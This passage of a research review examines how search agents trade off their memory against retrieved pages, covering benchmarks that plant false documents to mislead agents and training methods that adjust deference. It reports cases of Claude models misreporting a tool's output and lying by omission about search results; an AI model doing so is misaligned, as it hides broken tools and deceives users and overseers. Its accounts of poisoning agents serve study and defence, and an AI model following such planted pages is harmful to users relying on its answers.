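The earlier six-city example shows this. The agent is 90% sure of McComb and reads a page from a corpus that is right 95% of the time. If the page names McComb, an ideal reader's confidence in McComb rises from 90% to about 99.9%, and that answer has an EALR of about 0.10, treating it as one token. If the page names New Orleans, the probability of New Orleans rises from 2% to 66%, and that answer has an EALR of about 3.5. The agent trusts the corpus equally in both cases, but a judge would probably call the first run prior-driven, and an audit that planted the second page would record a switch.

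*From Evidence to Action* (2026) found a similar difference in agents that must consult records before taking an action. When the researchers withheld a decisive record, three agents still took the action in 46.5% to 53.5% of runs, 37 to 45 percentage points less often than with the record. In a subset of cases, the researchers instead altered the record to rule out the action, and the rate fell by 55 to 70 points. The two sets of cases weren't identical, but an agent that often acts without evidence can apparently still respond strongly to evidence against acting.

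Memory may also supply the agent's first hypothesis and shape its query, while the retrieved page supplies the answer. This is an inference, as no study here has tested it directly on trained search agents. *AgentIR* (2026) offers some support, noting that research agents use memory and earlier results to guess what to search for. It also describes a retriever that reads the agent's reasoning along with its query, so a guess could influence the results even if the query didn't mention it.

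The inference would also fit the audit by Yang and colleagues. Agents facing eight false copies switched much less often when they retrieved the true source than when they missed it, and a query built on a wrong hypothesis could be one reason they missed it. But pages clearly shape queries too. In the audit's song question, the agent took its next query from the planted claim.

Labeling a whole run as either prior-driven or evidence-driven cannot separate these stages. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) suggests a finer division. It evaluates whether each query follows from a gap in the agent's reasoning, whether the reasoning after a search uses the results, and whether the answer follows from the latest reasoning. Researchers could similarly label the origins of the query and the answer separately.

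A direct test would first run the agent without a search tool to establish what it remembers. Researchers would then let the agent write its own queries and record how often those queries contain the remembered answer. For comparison, they could run the same agent with neutral queries written by a model that sees only the question. In both conditions, they would edit the retrieved pages to support another answer and check whether the agent adopts it.

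*Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses part of this design. It takes runs in which an agent searched and answered correctly, replaces the fact that gives the answer, and counts how often the agent still gives its original answer. It also deletes the retrieved text just before the answer, while keeping the agent's reasoning. The deletion is harder to interpret, because an agent that has already copied the answer into its reasoning can repeat it after the text is deleted, and would appear to have relied on memory.

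If the agent relies on memory to write queries but takes its answer from the page, its own queries should often contain what it remembers, but it should usually adopt the edited answer whichever queries it used. If it also relies on memory for the answer, it should often keep its remembered answer after reading the edited page. Running the test before and after reinforcement learning would show which of these habits training changed.

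## Commercial models and deployed research products

Companies that sell search agents release only the finished version, so outsiders can't test the same agent before and after reinforcement learning. They also say little about how they train these agents. The training section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback but gives no details of any training with a search engine. Outsiders can therefore observe how a commercial model handles a doubtful page but can't trace that behaviour to a training environment.

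The available observations seem to conflict. In controlled tests, a single false document often changes a commercial model's conclusion. Yet users have seen commercial products keep giving outdated answers when shown evidence that those answers were wrong.

### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise* is a set of 100 research tasks based on records that its developers invented. Each task has two sets of ordinary business documents. Either set is enough to work out the answer, but no single document states it. One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made all three of that month's deliveries on time. To reach the answer, Brindle Components, the agent has to match vendor codes to names, check when certificates expired, and compare scheduled arrival times with actual ones.

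In the noisy version of the task, the developers keep all the true records in the collection and add one page, a trade-magazine review naming Orison Fabrication as the supplier that met both conditions. They ran five models in the same simple search agent, which could search up to 100 times and received five documents per search. The table shows averages over three runs. Conditional deference again covers only the tasks that a model solved on the clean corpus.

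| Model | Correct, clean corpus | Correct, false page added | Conditional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B solved so few tasks on the clean corpus that its deference rate is based on only about 13 tasks per run. MiMo and GPT-5.4 were equally accurate on the clean corpus but differed by 16 points in deference, so skill at the task did not determine how easily the page misled a model. The problem also occurred in a more elaborate agent, MiroFlow, where GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22%.

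Brindle Components and Orison Fabrication are invented suppliers, so no model can remember anything about them. The conflict in these results is therefore between documents, and a switch to Orison does not count as over-deference. The invented facts also remove a protection that models have on real topics. Wu and colleagues found that models often reject a figure that is far from what they remember, but models have no memory that would make one invented supplier less plausible than another.

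### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can fail in two ways on these tasks. It can stop searching before it finds a record that refutes the false page, or it can find one and give the false answer anyway. Let *r* be the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops. Let δ₀ be the probability that it gives the false answer if it has not found a refutation, and δ₁ the probability that it does so if it has. Then

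P(false answer) = (1 − *r*)·δ₀ + *r*·δ₁

The developers did not measure these three quantities across the benchmark, but their results for one GPT-5.4 run allow a rough calculation. With the false page in the corpus, the agent gave the false answer on 87 of the 100 tasks. It retrieved a complete set of true records on 16 tasks, and on at least 10 of those it still gave the false answer. If the number was exactly 10, the other 77 false answers came from the 84 tasks without a complete set. Treating a complete set as the refutation gives

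0.84 × 0.92 + 0.16 × 0.63 ≈ 0.87

If the agent had never given the false answer after retrieving a complete set, its rate of false answers would have fallen only from 87% to 77%. If it had always retrieved a complete set but used it no better, the rate would have been about 63%. To avoid most of the errors, it would have to improve at both retrieving complete sets and using them.

This calculation probably underestimates how often the agent saw a refutation, because a single late delivery is enough to rule out a supplier. An agent can also answer correctly without retrieving a complete set of records. On the clean corpus, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly but retrieved a complete set on only 45.

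In one run, the false page named a supplier called Rook Machining. The agent's searches returned records showing that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 arrived at 12:06 and that another supplier met every condition. The record of the late shipment came up again two searches later, but the agent still answered Rook Machining.

GPT-5.4 did much better, giving the false answer on only 8 of the 100 tasks, when the developers put all the true records and the false page directly into its prompt. The model can therefore reconcile most of these records when it has them all at once. During a search, the records needed to reach the right answer arrive a few at a time among other results, which may make them harder to combine, though the two tests also differ in other ways.

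The false page also made the agent stop sooner. GPT-5.4 averaged 7.1 searches per task on the clean corpus and 4.5 with the false page added. In the developers' mathematical model, suppose refuting the page takes *m* more searches and the agent has a probability *s* of giving up before each one. If it gives the false answer whenever it gives up, then

P(false answer) = 1 − (1 − *s*)ᵐ

An agent with a 20% chance of stopping before each of five searches has a 67% chance of stopping before it completes all five, even if it answers every task correctly on the clean corpus and never gives the false answer after finding a refutation. Raising the search limit would not help, because the agent stops before reaching it.

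A general instruction to verify its answer lowered GPT-5.4's conditional deference from 84% to 69%. A more specific instruction, which warned that summaries might state an answer directly and told the agent to check them against the underlying records, lowered it to 20%. Because that instruction described the trap in advance, the result does not show how well the agent would handle an unfamiliar one.

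The false page also had an advantage because it was the only one that stated an answer outright. When the developers replaced one set of records with a report stating the true answer, deference fell to 36%. Deference fell to 54% when the false claim appeared in a hedged, anonymous forum post instead of the trade review, but it barely changed when the claim appeared in an official audit report.

### False conclusions in research reports

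In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on real topics with a framework called MisKnow-Agent. The 100 tasks ask for long research reports. For each task, a language model proposed a false conclusion and wrote documents supporting it, and the researchers checked by hand that the conclusion was false. One document from the pilot stage projected that trust companies would become the fastest-growing part of China's financial industry.

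The first tests used two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each with three language models. Without a planted document, none of the reports reached the chosen false conclusions. With one planted document, an average of 54.7% of reports endorsed them, not counting reports that only mentioned or rebutted the conclusion.

As in *EchoSpec*, the control shows that the documents caused the change, but not that the models already knew the correct answer. Some of the conclusions were about methods or events that don't exist, so a model would have no memory of them. The 54.7% therefore probably includes both over-deference and cases where the model had no answer of its own.

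Adding more documents made little difference to the average, which was 61.0% with three and 58.3% with five. Search-R1, by contrast, had deferred more to eight false copies than to one. The number of search results may explain the difference. DeerFlow and WebThinker received ten results per search, which leaves room for other pages, while eight copies can fill all the results of a search that returns only three.

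The stage at which an agent read the documents mattered much more. Adoption averaged 40.5% when agents received the documents before starting their research, 44.2% when they received them partway through, and 85.5% when they received them just before writing their reports. An agent that reads a false document early can still come across evidence against it.

The models running these agents could recognise the documents as false. Zhu and colleagues kept a document only if five models with search tools all judged it misleading, and those five included the three models used in the agents. With three such documents among their search results, the same models wrote reports endorsing the false conclusions 50% to 76% of the time. When DeerFlow's instructions included a request to verify claims, its rates fell from 60–76% to 37–57%, so the agents could check sources to some extent but did not do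 so by default.

The study also included one closed commercial product, Gemini Deep Research. The researchers could not insert pages into its search results, so they supplied the documents through its interface for local sources and left its web search on. Gemini adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports when given one document and 54% when given three. When the three documents came from institutions with little apparent authority, the rate was 8%, compared with an average of 46.2% for the open-source agents.

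These rates might differ if Gemini found the same documents online, because people who supply a file usually want the agent to use it. To influence ordinary searches, an attacker would have to publish false text where the agent looks. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) studied this kind of attack in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*.

### When commercial models kept an outdated answer

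In November 2025, a day before Google released Gemini 3, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried to convince it that the year was 2025. The model's pretraining data ended in 2024, and it kept responding that the year was still 2024. According to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025), Karpathy showed it news articles, images and screenshots of Google search results, but it responded that they were fabricated and that he was trying to trick it. He then realised that he had forgotten to turn on its search tool. After he turned it on, the model looked up current headlines and responded by accepting the date and apologising.

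Gemini 3 had effectively rejected good evidence in favor of a wrong belief, then corrected itself once it could search. But turning on search changed several things at once. The evidence came from a tool rather than from a user arguing with the model, and the model could choose its own query and see many current pages. It is unclear from the conversation which of these changed its answer.

The model's belief about the year was also unusual, because a model can't learn today's date in pretraining and has to infer it from where its training data ends. A question about the year may therefore be a poor guide to how the model treats an ordinary remembered fact, such as a birthplace.

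Users described similar behaviour in other versions of Gemini. In the Google forum thread *Time craziness from the past*, a user reported sending Gemini 2.5 a screenshot of a phone with that day's date in March 2025, which the model called "hypothetical". Another user, in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the consumer web app but the wrong year in AI Studio, Google's developer platform. A reply attributed the difference to the web app's tools, including search.

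Gemini 3 did not always dispute texts that mentioned 2025. In *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a writer describes asking it to edit nonfiction about recent events in AI. Its summarised reasoning treated the text as a fictional scenario set in 2025, but it still edited it. A model can apparently use a document without treating it as true, so a test that checks only whether the model uses a text could overestimate how much of the text it treats as true.

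Nobody outside Google knows why Gemini was so suspicious. One commenter on *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* guessed that it could be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Such attacks may include strange claims about the model's situation, and an unexpected date might look similar. If this speculation is correct, training that protects a model from malicious pages could also make it reject accurate ones.

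### Denials that may not involve a conflict

In January 2026, a few hours after US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, WIRED asked several chatbots why it had happened. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen," and suggested that the confusion might come from sensational headlines or misinformation on social media. Marcus, in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*, adds that Perplexity, a search product, also got the news wrong, while Claude and Google's chatbot did not.

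WIRED said the errors were to be expected because the version of ChatGPT it used had no training data from after September 2024. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI chatbots can search the web* disputes that explanation. If the training cutoff were the main problem, the answers should have been consistently out of date, but Columbia's Tow Center for Digital Journalism found that they were not.

Whether the chatbots searched before answering matters more here than their training cutoffs. If ChatGPT answered without searching, that was its mistake, and it had no retrieved page to reject. If it searched and found only older pages, those pages may have agreed with its memory. It overrode a correct page only if it retrieved a report of the capture and still denied the capture, and the published answers don't show that it did.

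A product built around search can still get the date wrong. In May 2025, Google's AI search answers were denying that it was 2025. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) recorded the error as fixed by the end of the month. Quick fixes help users, but they can prevent outsiders from repeating a test even a few days later.

Anecdotes like these can show that a deployed system sometimes rejects correct information, but not how often, because people are much more likely to share a chatbot's strange denial than its routine acceptance of a news story. *DRNoise* and MisKnow-Agent report rates from repeated tests, but they mainly measure how often agents follow false documents, so an agent could do well by ignoring every summary and report.

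Neither kind of evidence can therefore show whether commercial agents rely on documents too much overall. Testing this would require having the same agent read both true reports of events after its training cutoff and equally plausible false ones, and recording its answers before it read them. Wu and colleagues used true and false documents in this way in 2024, but they supplied the documents and did not let the models search.

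### Misreported tool results

A model can also keep its own answer without reporting that a tool contradicted it. During automated testing of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic found that the model sometimes misreported a tool's output when the result was wrong or surprising. In one case, the correct answer to a maths problem was 491, but the testers made the tool return 492. The model reported to the user that the tool had returned 491.

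Anthropic traced the model's internal computation to see why. The model had worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its report, this earlier computation influenced it more strongly than the tool's output, which pushed it toward 492. Anthropic concluded that the model had not inserted the number in order to deceive.

After the model wrote 491, however, internal features associated with deception and mistakes became active. When Anthropic had the model continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic takes this as evidence that the model represented its report as false after writing it.

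Most of the experiments covered so far would have scored this response as a success, because they check only the final answer. The misreport harms the user even though the number is right, because it hides that the tool is broken. It would be worse if the model's own answer were wrong, because the user would think an independent source had confirmed it. Anthropic gives no overall rate for the behaviour.

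Anthropic also tested whether Claude Opus 4.5 would report everything it found. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025) describes giving the model fake search results that the user could not see. In some cases, the model lied by omission about Anthropic. A model can therefore leave what it read out of its answer for reasons other than disbelief.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports markedly improved honesty in agentic tasks. For example, its summary says the model fails to report flawed code much less often than earlier models did. This improvement is encouraging, but failing to report flawed code is a different problem from misreporting a tool's output when it contradicts the model.

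### Whether the channel changes what a model believes

The Gemini 3 episode suggests that models are more likely to accept a claim from a search tool than from a user, and experiments with other models partly support this. When Kawada and Kellis gave nine models wrong answers to arithmetic problems, every model adopted them more often when they came from a tool than when they came from the user. Depending on the model, the odds of adoption were from about 3 times to more than 100 times as high with the tool.

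The stated origin of the text explained much of the difference in influence. The tool's name hardly mattered, but users had more influence when they described doing a computation than when they only stated a number. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compared an answer from a lookup tool the model had called with a user's report that the tool had returned that answer. For most models, the user's report had nearly as much influence as the tool's answer.

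That result suggests Karpathy's screenshots of Google search results should have been fairly persuasive, but Gemini called them fabricated. Gemini may differ from the models in the experiment. Screenshots are also easy to fake, and a 2025 date would look like evidence of forgery to a model that treats 2024 as the current year.

In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) ran three small studies that tested the effect of the channel more directly. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code assigned to an item with a meaningless name, or abstain. Bronder placed a false code in different parts of the conversation and counted how often the model gave it.

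| Where the false code appeared | First study | Second study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier statement by the model | 0 of 22 | 0 of 24 | Not tested |
| Tool result | 14 of 24 | 7 of 24 | 57 of 60 |
| Tool result marked "unchecked" | 15 of 24 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Text in the user's message | Not tested | Not tested | 60 of 60 |

Whether the model had been told to consult a source seems to have mattered more than whether that source was a tool result or the user's message. In the first two studies, the instructions told the model to retrieve a particular record, which gave it a reason to look for the code there. The special authority that tool results seemed to have in those studies may therefore have come from the instructions. In the third study, the instructions told the model about both the tool result and the text in the user's message, and it accepted the false code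 almost every time from either source.

When the record was marked as unchecked, the model gave false codes about as often as it did with the plain record. When the code in the record was correct, the model gave it in only 3 of 12 trials, compared with 11 for the plain record. The label produced more abstentions without making the model better at telling true codes from false ones, though the samples are small and the marked record differed from the plain one in several other ways.

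The model in these studies remembered no code that could contradict the one it read. In the arithmetic experiments, where models could often work out an answer themselves, the channel made a large difference. The source of a claim may therefore matter most when the claim contradicts the model's own answer. If so, tests with invented facts, like Bronder's and *DRNoise*, would underestimate how much it matters whether a page comes from the user or from a search.

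In a separate set of 144 runs, Bronder gave Claude Opus 5 a reliable tool for checking the code. The model used the tool and answered correctly in every run. The prompt invited it to check, and one call was enough to settle the question. The agents in *DRNoise* could also check what they read, but they had to decide for themselves to keep searching and then piece the refutation together from several records.

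## Rewards that teach a model when to trust its memory

If a model repeats what nearly every page says, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward it for resisting a false one. Several groups have tried to create more chances by changing the reward or which answers the model attempts during training. Most of these groups supply the passages themselves, so their results come more from models that read what they are given than from agents that search.

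### Rewarding the passage's answer

In *Trustworthy Alignment of Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024) described an early method that aimed to make models defer more to retrieved passages. They altered Natural Questions passages by entity substitution, as Longpre and colleagues had done. The model received a reward if its response contained only the substituted answer, and an equal penalty if it contained the original. Responses with neither answer received a separate penalty. For example, if a passage was altered to change Britney Spears's birthplace from McComb to New Orleans, the model would be rewarded for answering New Orleans and penalized for answering McComb.

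Before this training, the chat version of Llama 2 7B gave the substituted answer on 46.0% of the questions it could answer from memory. Afterwards it did so on 94.9%, and its memorisation ratio fell from 40.0% to 0.7%. Supervised training had almost the same effect.

The results also depended heavily on which answers a model tried at first. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, which seldom produced the substituted answer unprompted, reached only 24.0%. The base version of Llama 2 7B received little reward for about the first 2,000 training episodes, then improved steeply once it began to produce substituted answers.

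The habit did not always carry over to more coherent false passages. On one set that Xie and colleagues built, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 67.0% to 77.1% for Vicuna 7B but fell from 73.5% to 64.9% for the chat version of Llama.

Zhang and colleagues trained on both original and altered passages, whether or not the model knew the answer, so their data include all four combinations of right or wrong memory with a right or wrong passage. In all four, they rewarded the model for following the passage. This reduces prior override but also directly trains over-deference.

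### Comparing answers with and without the passage

Knowledgeable-R1, the method in *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement*, rewards the factually correct answer. The model answers each training question several times from the question alone, and several more times with a passage added. The software then calculates how likely the model would have been to write the answers it gave without the passage if it had seen the passage. Training can raise that probability even if the model would almost never have written the remembered answer after reading the passage.

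The method scores each answer by exact match and calculates two advantages from the scores. The local advantage is the ordinary GRPO advantage, calculated separately for the answers written with the passage and those written without it. The global advantage uses the mean and standard deviation of both sets together.

Suppose a model is asked for the birthplace of the singer behind "Curious", and the page falsely gives New Orleans. Without the page, the model answers McComb three times and Houston once. With the page, it answers New Orleans all four times. Ordinary GRPO would use only answers written with the page, and since they all score 0, it would learn nothing from the question. Knowledgeable-R1 also has the remembered answers to compare them with:

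| Answer | Times given | Score | Local advantage | Global advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McComb, without the page | 3 | 1 | +0.58 | +1.29 |
| Houston, without the page | 1 | 0 | −1.73 | −0.77 |
| New Orleans, with the page | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.77 |

The local advantages of McComb and Houston train the model to answer from memory when it has no page. Their global advantages train it to give or avoid the same answers when it can see the page. For New Orleans, the local and global advantages are added together. Training therefore makes the model more likely to answer McComb and less likely to answer New Orleans when it sees the false page, even though it never wrote McComb with that page in view.

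When only the page is right, the comparison favors answers from the page instead. If the model answers Houston four times from memory and McComb four times from a true page, each Houston answer gets a global advantage of −1 and each McComb answer gets +1. Such questions are common, and the researchers expected them to gradually reduce the model's use of memory. They therefore multiply the negative advantages of remembered answers by a number β, between 0.01 and 1, and leave the positive ones unchanged.

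They recalculate β for every batch. Because the advantages within each comparison add up to zero, their formula simplifies to

β = 2*P*/*N* − 1, limited to the range from 0.01 to 1

where *P* is the total of the positive advantages of remembered answers with the passage in view, and *N* is the total size of the negative ones. Once the successes amount to less than about half of the failures, each failure counts for only 1% of its normal weight.

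If, in the invented training set from the earlier reward calculation, all 40 questions where only memory is right went like the New Orleans example and all 500 where only the page is right went like the Houston one, remembered answers would receive about 155 units of encouragement and 2,031 of discouragement. β would fall to 0.01, shrinking the discouragement to about 20. The model would still have a strong reason to use true pages, because page-based answers would keep their full reward of about 2,000 units on the 500 questions.

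In one training run, β fell from 0.23 to 0.01 within eight steps. The researchers take this as a sign that training had quickly adjusted to unreliable context. But under the formula, β falls when remembered answers do worse than page-based ones, so the drop suggests that the context was more reliable than the model's memory.

### What Knowledgeable-R1 gained and lost

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B. The main conflict data came from ConFiQA, a benchmark of true and counterfactual passages. It has one part for single-step questions, one for multi-step questions and one for passages with several altered facts. Half of the training passages were true and half were false.

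These data contain all four cases. The untrained Qwen 7B model answers about 28% of the test questions correctly without a passage. If the training questions are similar, only memory is right on about 14% of them, and only the passage is right on about 36%. Memory is therefore right in more than a quarter of the conflicts where only one source is right, compared with 7% in the invented set.

The table gives average accuracy over the three parts of ConFiQA. The last column includes only questions that the untrained model answered correctly without a passage.

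| Model | Training | True passage | False passage | False passage, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 68.8% | 10.9% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary GRPO | 78.3% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Knowledgeable-R1 | 77.2% | 36.9% | 78.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 67.8% | 21.4% | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ordinary GRPO | 80.1% | 38.8% | 71.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Knowledgeable-R1 | 78.0% | 47.0% | 82.1% |

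The paper's headline gain of 22.89% in counterfactual scenarios is the difference in percentage points between the two trained Qwen models in the last column. The gain was 32 and 33 points on the two harder parts of ConFiQA but only 3.5 on single-step questions. For Llama, the average gain was about 10 points. Ordinary GRPO had already improved both models substantially, so much of the total benefit came from putting false passages in the training data.

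According to the abstract, Knowledgeable-R1 causes no degradation when the context is fully accurate. This is true relative to the untrained models, but it did slightly worse than ordinary GRPO on average, and 4.3 points worse on one part of ConFiQA with Llama. Doubling the weight on page-based answers closed most of this gap in Qwen, but lowered accuracy on false passages from 37.3% to 32.7% on the part tested, still well above GRPO's 19.7%.

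Most of the benefit comes from the adaptive β. Without it, accuracy on the part of ConFiQA with several altered facts fell from 79.6% to 52.2% when only memory was right, not far above ordinary GRPO's 46.5%, but rose from 69.1% to 72.7% when only the page was right. The method therefore reduces over-deference mainly by penalizing wrong remembered answers less, which may increase prior override. The published scores don't show how many of the extra errors with the adaptive β were remembered answers rather than misreadings.

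Some of the improvement also came from better recall. On multi-step questions from the false-passage test, the untrained Qwen model answered 25.9% correctly with no passage, and the trained model answered 36.7%. The trained model answered even more correctly, 43.9%, when given a false passage, probably because the passages contain true details that help with the other steps. The test therefore doesn't measure only how well a model resists false information.

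### When false passages are rare in training

A developer who keeps the standard corpus would want to know whether Knowledgeable-R1 still works when pages almost never contradict what the model correctly remembers. The researchers varied the share of false passages in training, then tested Qwen 7B on multi-step questions with false passages. Without this training, the model's accuracy was 13.5%.

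| False passages in training | Ordinary GRPO | Knowledgeable-R1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14.3% | 17.3% | 3.0 points |
| 25% | 20.0% | 29.3% | 9.3 points |
| 50% | 26.9% | 43.9% | 17.0 points |

They conclude from the 1% result that the model learns to distinguish reliable from unreliable context, not just how often passages are wrong. The gain at 1% is some evidence for that, but most of the benefit disappears as false passages are removed. Pairing answers lets the model learn from every contradiction it meets in the data, but doesn't add new ones.

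### Teaching an agent whether to search

An agent that answers without searching retrieves no pages that could contradict its memory. Two methods train agents to decide when to do this, partly to save time and money. Both start from a set of questions, about half of which the model can already answer, and both use a search engine in training.

Huang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforced Internal-External Knowledge Synergistic Reasoning for Efficient Adaptive Search Agent*, built the choice into the reward of an agent called IKEA. A correct answer earns 1 point plus a bonus that shrinks with each search. A wrong answer earns a small consolation reward if the agent searched and nothing if it did not. Badly formatted runs score −1. With a maximum bonus of 0.2, a consolation reward of 0.05 and a limit of three searches, the rewards are:

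| Searches | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

If one search leads to the right answer 90% of the time, its expected reward is about 1.03. An agent that is more than 85% sure of its memory gets a higher expected reward by not searching, even when searching would make it right slightly more often.

The test sets were split equally between questions the model could sometimes answer from memory ("easy") and questions it could not ("hard"). The 7-billion-parameter IKEA averaged 50.1% exact match with 0.91 searches per question, while Huang and colleagues' own Search-R1 model averaged 45.0% with 1.85. Nearly half of the gain came from the easy questions of 2WikiMultiHopQA, a multi-step set, where IKEA scored 54.5% and Search-R1 35.4%. A model Huang and colleagues trained without a search engine scored 57.2% on those questions,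 so searching seems to have made Search-R1 miss many answers that a similar model could recall.

The search-related reward mainly reduced the number of searches. When Huang and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter agent without it, accuracy stayed at about 48.5% but searches rose from 1.07 to 1.86 per question. The mix of training questions also affected how often the agent searched. It searched 0.49 times per question after training only on easy questions and 1.44 times after training only on hard ones.

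In AdaSearch, Lin and colleagues train the decision to search separately, which avoids bonuses for searching less. In the first stage, the model practises answering each question from memory and with search, and earns 1 for a correct answer either way. The software then has the trained model answer each question several times from memory. If at least half the answers are right, it labels the question as one the model can answer without searching. In the second stage, the model reasons about whether its knowledge is sufficient, replies yes or no, and earns 1 if the reply matches the label. After training, the model makes this decision first for each new question, then either answers directly or starts to search.

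The 3-billion-parameter Qwen version made 34% fewer searches than Search-R1 and scored 36.0% against Search-R1's 38.1%. IKEA scored 35.3% in the same comparison, although it had beaten Search-R1 in its own paper's tests. The test questions are a likely reason for the reversal. Huang and colleagues made half of theirs easy, which favours an agent that relies on memory, while Lin and colleagues used the standard sets, where the models could answer far fewer questions from memory.

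### Skipping a search does not settle a conflict

Suppose an agent has high confidence that the singer of "Curious" was born in Houston. If it answers without searching, it gets the answer wrong and never retrieves the page that gives McComb as the birthplace. The user receives the same wrong answer that prior override would produce, though this is not strictly prior override.

When the Qwen version of AdaSearch decided that it could answer without searching, it was right only 45% of the time, and the Llama version was right 53% of the time. Given how much the Qwen model knows, it probably answered roughly a fifth of all questions wrongly without searching. Its total accuracy was still only about two points lower than Search-R1's, presumably because searching would have failed on many of those questions too. A stricter label, which required nine correct answers out of ten, raised the Qwen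 version's accuracy without search from 45% to 56% and its total accuracy to 36.8%, but also led to more searches.

Lin and colleagues also tested how agents handle a harmful page by placing a misleading document at the top of the first set of search results. It misled Search-R1 in 91.7% of cases and AdaSearch in 76.7%, which they report as a safety improvement. But Search-R1 searched in 97% of cases and AdaSearch in 80%. If the document could mislead an agent only when the agent searched, it misled Search-R1 in about 95% of the cases where it searched and AdaSearch in about 96%, so AdaSearch did better only because it searched less often, not because it was better at resisting the document.

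The training data are the reason. Both methods retrieve from the 2018 Wikipedia, so all four cases should occur, but the case where only memory is right should be rare. AdaSearch's second stage uses no documents. Both methods reduce over-deference by showing the model fewer pages, which may also leave more of its wrong memories uncorrected.

### Adjusting how much the memory contributes

*SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged and trains small controls inside it. Each layer of the model contains a feed-forward network, which earlier research links to recalling facts. SPARK multiplies each network's output by a number between 0 and 2, recalculated for every token from the model's current internal state. All the multipliers start at 1, so the model initially behaves as before. GRPO then adjusts the controls using a reward for correct, properly formatted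 answers.

To build the training data, Li and colleagues asked the model each question five times without documents and kept the questions where at least three answers agreed. When the agreed answer was wrong, they added a passage with the right one. When it was right, they added a related passage that did not contain it. The data therefore cover only two of the four possible cases, in roughly equal numbers: the model's memory is wrong and the passage is right, or the reverse.

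This design has two weaknesses. Some of the supposed conflicts may not be real, because a passage can omit the remembered answer without contradicting it. Also, exactly one source is right in every example, so a model could earn the full reward by learning to judge its own memory without learning to judge the page. That shortcut would fail whenever both sources were wrong.

Across six reading and question-answering sets, SPARK raised the average F1 score of Qwen3 1.7B from 56.0 to 67.0, but that of Qwen3 8B only from 75.1 to 75.9. Li and colleagues' version of Knowledgeable-R1 scored 62.1 and 75.4 on the same two models. SPARK also did better on ConFiQA, but Li and colleagues describe the correct answer there as the one that follows the supplied passage, whereas Knowledgeable-R1's researchers scored against the facts. If the two groups graded as they describe, a higher score would mean more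 deference to the passage in Li and colleagues' paper and more resistance to it in the Knowledgeable-R1 paper. SPARK should reduce both over-deference and prior override on conflicts like its training examples, but these scores don't show whether it does. It may increase prior override when the model is consistently wrong about something and treats that consistency as knowledge.

*Seeing through the Conflict* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares sources explicitly, without reinforcement learning. It trains two encoders to measure whether two texts concern the same subject and whether they agree on the facts. The method also estimates whether the model can answer the question alone, and inserts all three signals before the prompt as learned vectors. The encoders are trained on statements paired with paraphrases, contradictions and unrelated sentences. These pairs contain none of the four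 cases, because they don't involve the model's memory.

With these signals, Llama 3 8B recovered from gaps in its own knowledge in 69.2% of cases on one test, up from 42.4%, so the method appears to reduce prior override. Its effect on over-deference is unclear. The abstract reports that misleading passages overrode correct answers 29.3 percentage points less often, but the results table, which labels lower rates as better, shows the rate rising from 19.5% to 61.9% on the same test. Either the label is wrong or the method increased over-deference.

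Ye and colleagues also found that models replaced their own answer with the passage's about 42% of the time when the estimate of their ability to answer was low, and 4% of the time when it was high. This is sensible if the estimate is accurate, but a model that is confidently wrong would tend to keep its error.

### From supplied passages to an agent's own searches

Knowledgeable-R1 and SPARK receive a question and its passages together, so unlike a search agent, they can't look for a better source. Training a search agent to give its remembered answer whenever a page seems doubtful could make it less likely to look for one, particularly under an outcome reward.

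Memory is also a weaker fallback on the multi-step questions that search agents often face. Without documents, untrained Qwen 7B could answer 20.9% of HotpotQA questions but only 4.4% of MuSiQue questions. Knowledgeable-R1 beat ordinary GRPO by 3.5 points on HotpotQA and by 0.3 points on MuSiQue. These results suggest that the method helps little when the model has no answer to recall, although the tests mixed useful passages with irrelevant ones and included no deliberately false ones.

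Extra false passages do different damage when a model is given its passages than when it searches for them. Knowledgeable-R1's accuracy fell only from 43.9% to 40.1% as the number of misleading passages rose from one to eight. In *EchoSpec*, eight copies of a false page did much of their harm by keeping agents from finding the true source, which can't happen in a test that supplies the passages.

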